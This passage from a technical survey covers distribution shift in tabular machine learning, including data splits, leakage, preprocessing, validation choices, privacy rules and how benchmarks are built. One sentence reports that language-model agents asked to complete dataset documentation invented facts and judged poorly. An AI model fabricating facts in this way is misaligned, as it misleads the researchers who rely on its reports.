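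CatBoost led at first because it calculates counts and target averages for categories as part of its training, so with standard preprocessing it was the only model that got much feature engineering. Changing the encoding alone could make up the difference. Switching XGBoost to target encoding on the claims data raised its score from 0.40 to 0.99. On data from the insurer Porto Seguro, one-hot encoding raised it from 0.69 to 0.99.

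In a regression over all the runs, expert features improved leaderboard position by an estimated 20 points and extensive tuning by 12.5. Choosing a model other than CatBoost brought no significant gain. Leaderboard positions exaggerate some of these effects, because a tiny improvement in accuracy can move an entry past hundreds of near-identical ones. Tschalzev and colleagues also didn't repeat their runs to measure random variation. They treated the data as IID and excluded competitions in which time-sensitive features decided the result. The study shows that preprocessing can matter more than the choice of model, but it doesn't measure a shift gap.

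A feature that helps in a competition could be a bad one later. For example, on a Mercedes-Benz dataset, a model needed the row number as a numeric feature to reach the top ranks, but there is no reason to expect next year's row numbers to carry the same information.

*TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) automates some of this work. It adds ratios and products of numeric columns, target encodings of combined categories, and values relative to a group, such as an applicant's income divided by the average for their city. On 24 of TabArena's 51 tables, a model with these features beat the previous best result. All the tests used random splits. The group averages are computed from the training data and then stay fixed, so a general rise in incomes would make applicants look richer for their city than they are.

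Comparing preprocessing options on held-out training rows does not always identify the best one. *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (2026) found that no single pipeline was best across its datasets. On some of them, the preprocessing chosen by cross-validation did worse on the test rows than no preprocessing.

### Features built from unlabelled test rows

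In six of the ten competitions, the top solution that Tschalzev and colleagues reproduced used the test rows to build features. Kaggle's rules allow this, since contestants are given the features of these rows and only the labels are hidden. Contestants counted how often each category occurred in the training and test rows together, compressed the columns of both sets jointly, or checked whether a value from the training data also appeared in the test data.

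Including the test rows in the expert features improved results on all six datasets. On the Santander transactions dataset, the best single model scored 0.52 with standard preprocessing, 0.96 with expert features, and 0.99 when those features included the test rows. On two of the datasets, the expert features did not improve the best single model's score until they included the test rows.

Using test rows can help even if the data have not shifted, contrary to what Tschalzev and colleagues argue. In Amazon's competition on employee access, the training file had 32,769 rows and the test file 58,921, so a count over both uses nearly three times as many rows as a count over the training file alone and is more accurate. Gains from using test rows are therefore compatible with shift but do not prove it.

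Tschalzev and colleagues list four conditions under which using unlabelled test rows is legitimate outside competitions: the rows arrive in batches, predictions aren't needed instantly, the training data are still available, and retraining is feasible. A shop that predicts overnight which of the day's orders will be returned meets these conditions, but a lender that decides on each application while the customer waits does not. Refitting a scaler on new applicants also uses unlabelled test rows, and is easy to do by accident. TableShift's rules forbid using any information from the new population, so a method that refits its scaler on that population has an advantage over one that doesn't.

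### Grouped rows and text in BeyondArena

BeyondArena's developers tested some of their own preprocessing by switching it off and ranking the models again. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of models, the measure checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1, and exactly opposite rankings score −1. A second measure, the win rate, is how often models ranked better with BeyondArena's preprocessing than with the alternative.

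| Data | BeyondArena's preprocessing | Alternative | τ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped, one label per row | Drop the group identifier | Keep it | 0.43 | 71% |
| Grouped, one label per group | Replace the identifier with 50 summaries of the group's rows | Keep it | 0.81 | 71% |
| Short text | Language-model embedding | Word-frequency scores | 1.00 | 78% |
| Long text | Language-model embedding | Word-frequency scores | 0.89 | 6% |

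The grouped tests compared seven models. When each row had its own label, one identifier column reversed the order of 6 of the 21 pairs of models, giving a tau of 0.43. An example of such data is a table of patients from several hospitals, used to predict each patient's outcome at a hospital absent from training. When each group had one label, as when a bank decides from many transactions whether a customer is a fraudster, only 2 pairs reversed.

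Five of the seven models did better with the preprocessing. TabPFN-2.6, a tabular foundation model, did substantially better without it, so *Beyond IID* concludes that the benchmark understates that model's performance. The summaries for a new group come from its own unlabelled rows, as in the Kaggle solutions, so all of those rows must be available at prediction time.

These grouped results are evidence under shift, because the test groups were absent from training. But they compare models only on the new groups, so they don't measure the size of the shift gap. The text results are weaker evidence because they come from three kinds of model that need little compute, use one split per dataset, and pool every text table regardless of how its rows were split.

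### Comparing robustness between papers

Preprocessing can make robustness results from different papers impossible to compare. Suppose one team trains a robust method on raw hospital codes and reports that the AUC fell by 0.20 after 2008, and another trains an ordinary random forest on the grouped concepts and reports a fall of 0.06. A reader would conclude that the robust method is useless, even though it might have done much better than standard training on the same raw codes.

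In hospital research, *MIMIC-Extract* (2019) identifies the lack of standard preprocessing and patient selection as a particular obstacle to reproducing results. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) notes that papers on intensive care often chose their tasks and preprocessing ad hoc.

A fair test of preprocessing under shift holds the model fixed. *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (2025) does this by training random forests on the output of every feature-transformation method it compares. It uses 16 public tables, each split so that at least one feature is distributed differently in training and test rows. This guarantees some covariate shift, but the split doesn't correspond to a real event such as a new record system, where preprocessing mattered most.

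Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, gave all the models in TableShift the same preprocessing. Differences between methods there can't come from one team having prepared its columns better, though a shared pipeline can still suit some models more than others, as it suited CatBoost on the Kaggle data. Inconsistent preprocessing makes published results hard to combine, but a benchmark builder can avoid that problem by fixing one pipeline. Researchers could have done this for tables as early as they did for images, so preprocessing can't fully explain why robustness is studied less for tables.

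## How do random data splits hide shift?

According to *Beyond IID*, the vast majority of earlier tabular benchmarks treated their rows as IID, often wrongly, and so picked test rows at random. A random split puts rows from every month, city and large customer in both the training and test sets, in roughly the same proportions. Any shift in the table then affects both sets equally, so the test can't show how the model will do on data from a new period or place.

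### One table of transactions, two analysts

*Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts, Alice and Bob, who have the same table of transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions for investigators to follow up. Bob wants to stop fraud on new transactions in real time. Alice's unchecked transactions come from the same historical pool as her training data, so a random split matches her task, and a test on later transactions would make her model look worse than it is. Bob's model is used only on transactions that come after its training data, so he needs a temporal split, in which every test row is later than every training row. A random split would make him overrate any model that benefits from information about the future.

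A grouped split keeps all the rows of one group, such as a customer or a hospital, in either the training set or the test set. It suits a bank that wants to know how its model will do on new customers. A temporal split can still leave the same customers in both sets, and a grouped split can leave the same dates in both, so a table with both kinds of shift may need two tests.

BeyondArena chose each table's split to suit its task, which gave random splits for 103 tables, temporal splits for 21 and grouped splits for 18. For temporal tables, it set a test period as long as the application required, then moved the cut-off date back in steps to get several tests from the same data.

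### How a random split leaks

Leakage means that the training data contain information the model would lack in real use. Suppose a thief makes ten purchases with one stolen card, and the bank trains on a random 80% of all transactions. If one of the ten lands in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model can learn that card's pattern, which raises its test score even if it would miss fraud on the next stolen card.

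Random splits also hide shift by putting rows from neighbouring dates in both the training and test sets. In the half-hourly New South Wales electricity table, a random split that trains on 80% of the rows leaves 96% of the test rows with at least one direct neighbour in training. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) report that retrieval-based models, which predict from the most similar training rows, can reach almost 100% accuracy on this table under a random split.

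A random split can hide shift even without leakage. In the recession example, 16% of applicants with one recorded income defaulted before the recession and 34% after it. Suppose the lender has a year of such loans, the same number each month, and the recession started after nine months. A model trained on a random three quarters of the loans estimates a default rate of

0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 34% = 20.5%

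The held-out quarter of the loans has the same mixture as the training data, so the estimate looks right. If the recession continues, the next applicants will default at a rate of 34%. If the lender had trained on the first nine months and tested on the last three, it would have compared an estimate of 16% with an actual rate of 34% and known that something had changed.

### An audit of 100 datasets

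Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare models on tabular data. They found leaks in 11, and considered 13 synthetic or impossible to trace and 25 not really tabular, such as images flattened into rows. Among the datasets without such problems, 53 held data that was collected over time and could have drifted, so they needed a temporal split. Only 15 of these had the timestamps to make one, probably in part because data owners remove dates to protect privacy.

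The table gives counts for the five collections that the audit lists separately, including one that Gorishniy and colleagues used in 2024. Some datasets belong to more than one collection.

| Collection | Datasets | With leaks | Call for a temporal split | Have the timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 44 | 7 | 22 | 5 |
| TabZilla | 36 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| TableShift | 15 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
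| Gorishniy and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Wild-Tab | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the 15 datasets with timestamps come from TableShift, a benchmark built to study shift. A temporal split was rarely possible in the collections that most researchers used to compare tree-based models with neural networks.

Most of the 11 leaks come from the random split. In a bike-sharing table, the task is to predict the number of bikes in use at a given time, and the random split puts rows from nearly the same time in both training and test. A table of hand gestures comes from seven videos of three people, so a random split puts parts of the same video on both sides. A table on Facebook comments contains the same posts at several moments, and one on repeat arrests seems to contain many duplicate rows. A table on the speed of matrix multiplication has a different kind of leak, which no choice of split would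 fix. Each row has four measured running times, and researchers left three of them among the features when predicting the fourth.

The figure of 53 involves some judgement. It includes the California Housing table, whose rows all come from the 1990 US census, and the Adult income table, which comes from 1994 census data. Randomly splitting data from a single census does not leak future data into training. House prices have changed since 1990, but testing for the effect of that change would require data from a second census, which the California Housing table doesn't include.

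Random splits also spread because researchers reuse them from earlier work. OpenML, a large public repository, packages datasets with evaluation procedures, and TabZilla reused training and test splits that an earlier benchmark had used for years. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* that researchers tend to adopt such set-ups without inspecting the data. They found three more datasets with leaking columns in the collection by Grinsztajn and colleagues. The leaks had inflated every model's scores, and removing them often changed the ranking.

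### Random and temporal tests on the same tables

Rubachev and colleagues measured how the choice of test rows affects results on the eight tables they had collected for TabReD. Four come from Kaggle competitions and cover Moscow house prices, home insurance, shopping offers and loan defaults. The other four come from a large technology company, which uses such data to predict cooking times for restaurant orders, delivery times, driving times and temperature. For each table, they made three temporal splits by sliding a window along the timeline, and three random splits of the same size. They ran XGBoost, a plain neural network, a network with a richer encoding of numeric columns (MLP-PLR) and TabR, a retrieval-based model, from 15 random starting points each.

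Scores were generally worse on later test rows than on randomly chosen ones, and they varied more between random initializations, most clearly for house prices, delivery times and shopping offers. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six of the eight tables with later test rows. TabR also looked better on random splits, where it beat the plain neural network on cooking times and insurance, and even beat XGBoost on temperature.

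Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to shift, or may be better at exploiting leakage under a random split. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't measure the shift gap for one fixed model, because the random split changes the training rows as well as the test rows. A model trained on a few rows from the test period learns something about that period, just as the lender's estimate rose from 16% to 20.5% once the training data included some recession loans.

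Although its lead was smaller, XGBoost still beat the other single models in the main comparison on temporal splits, with an average rank of 2.9 against 3.8 for MLP-PLR and 5.0 for the plain network. Only an ensemble of MLP-PLR networks did better, at 2.4. Newer retrieval-based models had done well on earlier benchmarks, but the two tested on TabReD ranked 5.6 and 6.0, behind the plain network. One likely reason is that the most similar past row can carry an outdated label, a problem that *TabDivER* (2026) also describes for tabular foundation models on these tables. However, TabReD's tables also have many more columns than the older ones, so time is not the only difference between the benchmarks.

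On the loan table, the model's error seemed to fall in later months even as the data became less like the training data. Rubachev and colleagues explain that outcomes can become easier to predict, and that a model trained on those later months would have done even better. A lender that tracked only its error rate would have missed the shift.

They also tried two methods meant to help under shift. One was CORAL, with nine periods of the training data as its source domains. The other refitted the last layer of the network on the latest 20% of the training rows. Neither improved on the plain network.

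BeyondArena's developers ran a similar check on two grouped tables, comparing grouped with random test sets for six kinds of model. In the first table, musk, each row describes one shape a molecule can take, and the task is to predict whether the molecule smells of musk. Under random splits almost every model had an error of zero, because other shapes of the same molecule were in the training data. The second table records how long programs take to solve logic problems, and it also became much easier under random splits. Kendall's tau between the grouped and random rankings was 0.60 for musk and 0.49 for the logic problems, which means that about 20% and 25% of model pairs changed order if no models tied. These results show how much a random split can distort a ranking, but *Beyond IID* presents the two tables as examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

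### Which rows should a modeller hold out for validation?

Besides the test rows, modellers hold back validation rows to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. TabReD splits its rows by time, with training rows first, then validation rows, then test rows. This order seems like the obvious choice because it makes validation resemble the test.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's later test rows and changed only the split of the earlier rows between training and validation. Picking the validation rows at random improved the test results of 11 models by 2.17% on average. The gains ranged from 0.73% for MLP-PLR to 4.30% for the plain network, and XGBoost gained 1.79%.

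They trace the result to two weaknesses of TabReD's order. Training lag is the time between the training rows and the test period. Using the latest rows for validation means not training on them, although they resemble the test period most. Validation bias arises because the test rows are further in time from the training rows than the validation rows are, so a model that does well in validation may still be a poor choice for the test. The lender's year of loans shows both effects, if the recession lasts through the following quarter:

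| Loans held out | Loans trained on | Estimated default rate | Rate among held-out loans | Rate in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three months | Months 1 to 9 | 16% | 34% | 34% |
| Random quarter | The rest, from all months | 20.5% | 20.5% | 34% |
| First three months | Months 4 to 12 | 22% | 16% | 34% |

Holding out the last three months of loans gives the lender the clearest warning of shift but the worst model, because it removes every recession loan from the training data. Holding out a random quarter of the loans leaves some recession loans for training, so the model is better, but the test gives no warning of the shift.

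Cai and Ye measured the effects of lag and validation bias separately with three neural models. Moving the training rows closer to the test period, with the same validation and test rows, improved results by 1.62% on average. The gain was largest for ModernNCA, a retrieval-based model, at 2.19%. Reducing validation bias, with the same training and test rows, improved results by 0.59%. They then took the validation rows from before the training period instead of after it, which worsened results by 0.91%, less than the gain from removing the lag.

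Their recommended split therefore puts the validation rows at the start, separated from the training rows by about the same interval as the test rows, and trains right up to the test period. This assumes that data change about as much over a given interval backwards as forwards, which held for most of the tables when they measured the distance between the feature distributions of different periods. The new split improved results by 2.18%, practically the same as random validation, but with steadier scores. Compared with TabReD's split, the standard deviation of the scores rose by 17% on average with the new split and by 154% with random validation. A few models account for much of the 154%, including LightGBM at 616%, while the plain network's scores hardly became less stable.

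This is consistent with TabReD's finding that randomly chosen test rows give misleading results. A test set should measure how well a model will perform on later data, while a validation set should help build a good model without using up the most useful training data. A random quarter of the loan table makes a poor test set because the lender finds no error on it, but holding it out still leaves some recession loans for training.

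On BeyondArena's temporal and grouped tables, non-random validation did better on average than random validation for all three kinds of model checked. This seems to conflict with TabReD's results, but BeyondArena uses cross-validation. For a temporal table, it splits the training data into periods, trains models that each leave out one period, and averages their predictions. There are usually eight models, and only one lacks the latest period, so this method avoids most of the training lag that hurt performance with TabReD's time-ordered split.

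The gain from random validation may depend on the amount of data. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) varied the training set from 10,000 to about ten million rows and compared validation rows from the training period with rows from a later one. The training rows were the same in both cases, so training lag played no part. At small sizes, the choice of validation rows made little difference. From about a million rows, networks chosen on rows from the training period kept improving on that period while getting worse on later data, most clearly for temperature, cooking times and flight delays. LightGBM was less affected. The TabReD experiments used at most about 600,000 rows per table, so Cai and Ye's gain from random validation may not carry over to a company with many millions of rows.

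### Giving the model the date

Modellers often drop the timestamp before training because it seems like noise. Cai and Ye found that networks then lost information about time. In the insurance table, the rows differed by weekday and season and drifted over the years, but a plain network's internal representation only weakly separated weekdays from weekends.

Feeding in the date as a plain number doesn't work well, since every test date is larger than any date in training. Their time embedding turns a timestamp t into waves with a known period T:

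sin(2πkt/T), cos(2πkt/T) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

If t counts days and T is 7, a Monday at t = 0 is encoded as (0, 1) for k = 1, the following Thursday as (0.43, −0.90), and the next Monday as (0, 1) again, so a restaurant's Mondays look alike every week. Larger values of k add faster waves, which let the model fit more complicated weekly patterns. Cai and Ye used yearly, monthly, weekly and daily periods and passed the waves through a small trainable layer. They also offered the standardised timestamp as an optional column, to capture any steady trend.

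The embedding improved results by 0.54% on average across three neural models. Most of this came from the plain network, which gained 1.31%, while ModernNCA gained 0.30% and MLP-PLR gained 0.01%. Encoding the date as a plain number made results 0.05% worse, and splitting it into year, month, day and so on made them 0.39% worse. The embedding's gains are much smaller than the gain from a better validation split. A calendar pattern also helps only if it continues, so the embedding wouldn't have helped the lender predict a recession.

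Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, use the date to reinterpret the other columns. Their example is a salary, which has a fixed value in money but may count as high in one year and ordinary a few years later. For each feature x, a small network takes the time embedding and produces a scale γ, an offset β and a shape parameter λ, all of which depend on the date:

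new x = γ(t) · YJ(x; λ(t)) + β(t)

Here YJ is the Yeo-Johnson transformation, which for x ≥ 0 equals ((x + 1)^λ − 1)/λ. With λ = 1 it leaves x unchanged, and a smaller λ pulls in a long tail of high values.

The method resembles refitting a scaler. In the earlier example, where the mean income rose from 50 to 70, setting λ = 1 and γ = 0.1 and changing β from −5 to −7 maps both means to 0. Unlike refitting, the method requires only the date, not a batch of new applicants. It also learns from past outcomes how far to adjust, so it need not treat every rise in income as a change of form. However, the network has to extrapolate γ, β and λ to dates after its training data, and an unexpected jump in incomes would make their values wrong.

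Cai and Ye tested modulation on TabReD with their improved validation split. It improved the plain network by 2.09%, and adjusting only the input columns improved it by 1.83%. With modulation, TabM, a network that works as an ensemble, had the best average rank of the 20 methods, at 3.5. CatBoost averaged 4.4, and TabM without modulation averaged 7.3. They describe this as the first time a neural method has consistently beaten boosted trees under temporal shift. The modulated TabM scored better than CatBoost on five tables, tied on one, and scored worse on loan defaults and temperature. The trees had no comparable way to use the date, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have gained from one.

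### How much shift did the habit conceal?

Some tabular datasets include dates that researchers could have used to detect shift, but random splits hid the shift. In the electricity and bike-sharing datasets, these splits made prediction look like a solved or nearly solved problem and favoured models that look up similar rows. Researchers who chose models by these results had little reason to suspect that shift mattered.

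In the larger part of the audit, 38 of the 53 datasets that called for a temporal split had no timestamps. Researchers could not have tested those 38 for shift over time, although a grouped or geographical split might have revealed other shifts in some of them. We don't know how much accuracy models would lose over time on these datasets.

Random splitting also explains little of the difference between tables and images. ImageNet's standard test photographs come from the same source as its training photographs, yet image researchers built and collected shifted test sets. Researchers could have done the same for tables with the public census data.

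Random splits have become less common but are still used. BeyondArena uses temporal or grouped splits for 39 of its 142 tables. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (November 2026) measured how much different kinds of leakage inflate scores on tables, but it used only random splits and left temporal and grouped tests for later work.

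## Why are there so few datasets on which to study shift?

Many tables meet some of the requirements for studying distribution shift, but few meet all of them. A researcher needs a real prediction task, a column that gives the time or source of each row so that the data can be split on it, enough rows on both sides of the split, documentation of the columns, and permission to share the data.

Gardner and colleagues included a dataset in TableShift only if it was publicly available, came with a data dictionary (a file that defines the columns), contained no simulated data, and had at least three features and 1,000 rows. Tuned standard models also had to perform worse on the shifted data by a statistically significant margin. The sepsis table covers two hospitals, but splitting it by hospital produced no drop in performance, so they trained on patients who had spent up to 47 hours in intensive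 care and tested on those who had stayed longer. Because TableShift includes only datasets where performance drops, researchers can use TableShift to compare how methods cope with a drop, but not to estimate how often shift causes one.

Both sides of the split need enough rows to measure a loss in accuracy. For the home equity loans in TableShift, *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* had 6,914 OOD test rows but only 278 ID test rows. At an accuracy of 70%, the ID figure has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 278), or 2.7 points, against 0.6 points for the OOD figure. A loss of 22.58 points is still obvious, but a loss of 1.25 points, as in TableShift's income task, would be hard to distinguish from noise.

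### Which shift columns do privacy rules remove?

Dates and places are the natural columns for a shift test, but they also help identify people. The main US privacy rule for health data comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and binds care providers, health insurers and the clearinghouses that process health transactions. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) administers the rule, which does not restrict de-identified data. The HHS *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two ways to de-identify patient records.

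The first, called safe harbour, is to delete 18 types of identifier. Most of them, such as names and telephone numbers, are useless for measuring shift, but two entries matter:

- **Dates.** Every element of a date directly related to the patient has to go, except the year.
- **Places.** Every geographic unit smaller than a state has to go, except the first three digits of the ZIP code where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people.

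A hospital chain could therefore publish records that let researchers train on 2015 and test on 2019, or train on Ohio and test on Texas. It could not publish the month of admission, which might show the effect of a flu season or a new treatment guideline. Testing on an unseen hospital is also harder, because a hospital's name usually reveals its city. Replacing the name with an arbitrary code would avoid this, but then researchers could not look up how the hospitals differ.

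The second way is for a statistical expert to determine and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The file can then keep finer dates and places. HHS acknowledges that de-identification loses information and can make data less useful.

Hospitals can also share a "limited data set" without fully de-identifying it. NIH (2019), the US medical research agency, lists 16 identifiers that such a file must omit, including names and medical record numbers. According to Montana State University's *Limited Data Set*, admission and discharge dates, the city and the full ZIP code may stay. But the file still counts as protected health information, so the recipient must sign a data use agreement. US law therefore lets researchers who sign use these detailed dates and locations to study shift, but keeps those columns out of benchmarks that anyone can download.

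The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no comparable list of columns to delete. Data are personal if someone could reasonably identify the person they describe, and replacing names with codes generally doesn't change that. A European hospital or bank has to judge the risk of each release, and precise dates or places increase that risk.

### Shifted dates in hospital records

MIMIC, a database of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, supplies two of TableShift's tasks. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2016), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*, describe a version that covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients between 2001 and 2012. To hide the dates, they moved all of each patient's records by a single random offset into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves the intervals between events, the time of day, the weekday and the approximate season, but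 removes the actual year, which the safe-harbour list allows to stay.

MIMIC-III still marks which of the hospital's two record systems some of the data came from. A researcher can use this to separate stays before and after the 2008 change of software, but can't follow performance from year to year as Nestor and colleagues did, because that requires the real year of each stay. TableShift splits both of its MIMIC tasks by the patient's type of health insurance rather than by time.

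MIT's *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020) announced a new way of shifting dates that gives the approximate year of admission. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, explain that each patient now has one shifted "anchor year" and a three-year period that contains the real year. If a patient's anchor year is 2158 and the period is 2011–2013, a stay dated 2160 took place between 2013 and 2015, so a researcher splitting the data at the end of 2013 cannot tell which side it belongs on. After dropping such stays, a researcher could train on 2008–2019 and test on 2020–2022, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic, but could not split the data by month or by single year.

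| Release | Time | Place | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Year | State, and three digits of the ZIP code in larger areas | Anyone |
| Limited data set | Full dates | City, state and ZIP code | Recipients who sign an agreement |
| MIMIC-III | Intervals, weekday and rough season, but no year | One hospital | Trained researchers who sign an agreement |
| MIMIC-IV | Intervals and a three-year period | One hospital | Trained researchers who sign an agreement |

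To get MIMIC-III, a researcher must take a course on protecting human research participants, sign a data use agreement and wait at least a week for approval. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the database, permits only scientific research and requires users to report anything that might identify a person or institution. These conditions are light enough that many researchers have used MIMIC, but they are more awkward for a benchmark that combines many sources, because anyone who derives a new dataset from MIMIC is supposed to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement. TableShift provides code that builds each table from its original source instead of hosting the data.

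Researchers often use only part of TableShift, probably in part because of access. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used the twelve datasets it describes as publicly available. *TabMF* (2026) used nine tasks to test whether its numerical summaries of whole datasets reflect how severe a shift is. It ranked the tasks by the distance between the ID and OOD summaries and by the average loss of accuracy, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they agree exactly. The two versions of the method scored 0.933 and 0.917. With only nine tasks, swapping two neighbours in a ranking can change the score by 0.017, as much as the difference between the versions, so *TabMF* doesn't treat this difference as evidence that one version is better.

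### Commercial secrecy

HIPAA does not bind shops, delivery firms or most lenders, but they seldom publish their tables either. Rubachev and colleagues found that tables with many useful features are common in industry but scarce in research, because companies often keep them proprietary. One reason for secrecy is that a table's columns can show competitors how the company sets prices or chooses customers.

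Some company tables with what a shift test needs, including a date, did become public. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses loans issued through LendingClub, a US lending platform, between June 2007 and December 2018. *When to Trust a PFN* uses a Portuguese bank's records of telemarketing calls and splits them at the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which the table's interest rates and consumer confidence figures changed abruptly.

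The LendingClub file contains only resolved loans, and this filter can create a shift even when the borrowers have not changed. Suppose a lender closes its file six months after issuing 100 three-year loans, when 5 borrowers have defaulted, 5 have repaid early, and 90 are still paying. The file would include only the 10 resolved loans, so its default rate would be 50%, even if only 20 of the 100 borrowers eventually default. A test on the newest loans would then measure the effect of the filter as well as any change in the borrowers.

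### Tables scraped from the web

Image and text researchers can collect material first and choose the task later. To build a shifted test set of dog photographs, they can download pictures from a different website and pay people to label them. Text from the web already comes with its source address and often a date. Medical images are an exception because they fall under the same privacy rules as other patient records.

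Gardner and colleagues' privacy objection to scraping tables holds for patient records and loan files, but the web has plenty of other tables. GitTables contains about a million tables from files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and TabLib, released in 2023, has about 627 million from GitHub and a large crawl of the web. Such collections can be used to pretrain models but are much less useful for testing robustness to shift.

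One of these files might be called "loans_final" and have the columns "amt", "st", "dt" and "flag". "flag" could record defaults or consent to marketing. "st" could be the state, which would make it a good column to split on, or the status of the loan. "dt" could be the date of application or the date of default. If it is the date of default, it would be blank for everyone who repaid, and a model could predict default just from whether it is blank. Even a researcher who guesses all this correctly needs loans from a second place or period, with the same columns and the same definition of default, to test a model under shift.

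Data repositories usually include some description of each file, but *Beyond IID* reports that most of the descriptions checked for BeyondArena lacked the information needed to decide whether a dataset was suitable. Language-model agents that tried to fill the gaps invented facts and judged poorly, so people did the work instead. Better models may find documentation elsewhere, but they can't recover facts that nobody recorded.

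### How much work a benchmark takes

BeyondArena's developers collected 1,128 datasets from 21 earlier benchmark studies, public repositories, competition sites and government websites. They kept 142, or 12.6%. Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or did not come from a prediction task. Duplicates were hard to spot because users had re-uploaded the same data under new names without crediting the source. *Beyond IID* suggests that Kaggle's upvotes and medals may have encouraged some users to disguise copies as original contributions.

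For each temporal table, the curators checked that every feature would have been available at prediction time. The 39 tables with temporal or grouped splits make up 3.5% of the original 1,128. This percentage understates how many tables could show shift, because the developers also wanted tables for random splits. Some of the 39 are very small, such as a 181-row table on pancreatic cancer in mice and a 195-row table on the voices of people with Parkinson's disease.

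Assembling a single table can also take a lot of work. The sepsis table was built from more than 40,000 files. For their lead task, Gardner and colleagues joined nearly 100 files from a US health survey, each with different features. The survey restricts access to data on children aged one to five, so the task leaves out an age group for which lead is especially dangerous. Their diabetes task uses a telephone survey that includes some questions only every other year, so they dropped the years in between, when many columns would have been empty.

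### From Adult to Folktables

For many years, researchers who needed data about people used the Adult table, which has 48,842 rows from a 1994 US survey and labels each person by whether they earned more than $50,000. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to the UCI repository in 1996 as a benchmark for machine-learning algorithms. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 papers on fairness alone that used it.

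Adult's documentation gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. To identify it, Ding and colleagues compared Adult's columns with more than 400 variables in the Current Population Survey, and matched 13 of its 15 columns exactly. They also showed how much the $50,000 cut-off affects results. It was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A simple model was 92.7% accurate for women and 85% overall, mainly because very few women were above the cut-off.

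Adult's main defect for research on shift is that it covers one year and doesn't record the state, so researchers could compare demographic groups but not times or places. Ding and colleagues replaced it with Folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. The five tasks are to predict income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and a long commute. Each task has a separate dataset for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, or 255 datasets in total. The income task has 1,664,500 rows for 2018 alone. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state and tested it on another, accuracy could go up or down.

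Folktables was possible because the Census Bureau had already paid to collect the data. The bureau sends the American Community Survey to about 3.5 million households a year, the law requires them to answer, and the bureau documents every question. It protects privacy by limiting how precisely the public files show where someone lives, but the files still include the state and the year, so researchers can study shift across states and over time.

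Many later benchmarks depend on such surveys. Eight of TableShift's 15 tasks come from US public surveys. A survey collects the features and the label at about the same time, so the label isn't a future outcome like a loan default. BeyondArena excludes survey data collected for scientific discovery rather than prediction. Some survey tasks are still realistic. For example, a clinic could use a questionnaire to decide which children need a blood test for lead. The income task is less realistic, since a company estimating its customers' incomes would rarely have their census survey answers.

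In November 2026, *When to Trust a PFN* still used Adult, a set of 1994 census records, as one of its shift datasets, alongside newer ones from the American Community Survey.

### What competitions, company releases and synthetic tables lose

Competitions such as Kaggle's, which supplied half of TabReD's tables, offer real business problems. But organisers withhold some of the data to score the contestants, and the hidden part may be what a shift test needs. The medical competition behind TableShift's sepsis task used a third hospital for scoring, and that hospital's records are not public. TableShift found no gap between the two hospitals whose records are public.

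Many of the Kaggle datasets also do not allow redistribution, so BeyondArena publishes code that recreates each table, plus a backup copy in case the original disappears. One original disappeared when Kaggle removed a competition run by the trading firm Jane Street.

The four new tables that Rubachev and colleagues obtained from a technology company are among the largest public ones with dates. Each has 6.0 to 10.6 million rows, and one has 1,026 features. But the release lacks precise information about what the features mean, so a researcher who finds concept shift in the delivery-time table can't easily look for the missing column the way Liu and colleagues did with English proficiency. Methods that give column names to a language model won't work well either. TabReD also has no medical, scientific or social data.

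Another option is to create shifts by mixing real rows in different proportions. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, the share of out-of-distribution rows in the older and newer batches of data ranges from 40% and 60%, respectively, in the mildest case to 0% and 100% in the most severe. The paper also adds known faults to the feature values. Because the experimenters set the size and cause of each shift, they can check whether a method estimates them correctly. But this tests the method only on populations already in the table and on faults the experimenters thought of.

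A bank that can't release its loans could train a generator on them and publish synthetic loans, but this can remove or soften the shift. In the recession example, a generator trained without the date column would learn the year's average default rate and use it throughout. A generator that learned the dates imprecisely would turn the sudden jump from 16% to 34% into a gradual rise, and a robust method would look better on the synthetic loans than on the real ones. *Seq2Synth* (2026) benchmarks how faithfully generators reproduce the time structure of such tables. Measuring this for the bank's loans requires the real data, so outside researchers would have to trust the bank's check.

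## What happened when models and robust methods were tested on shifted tables?

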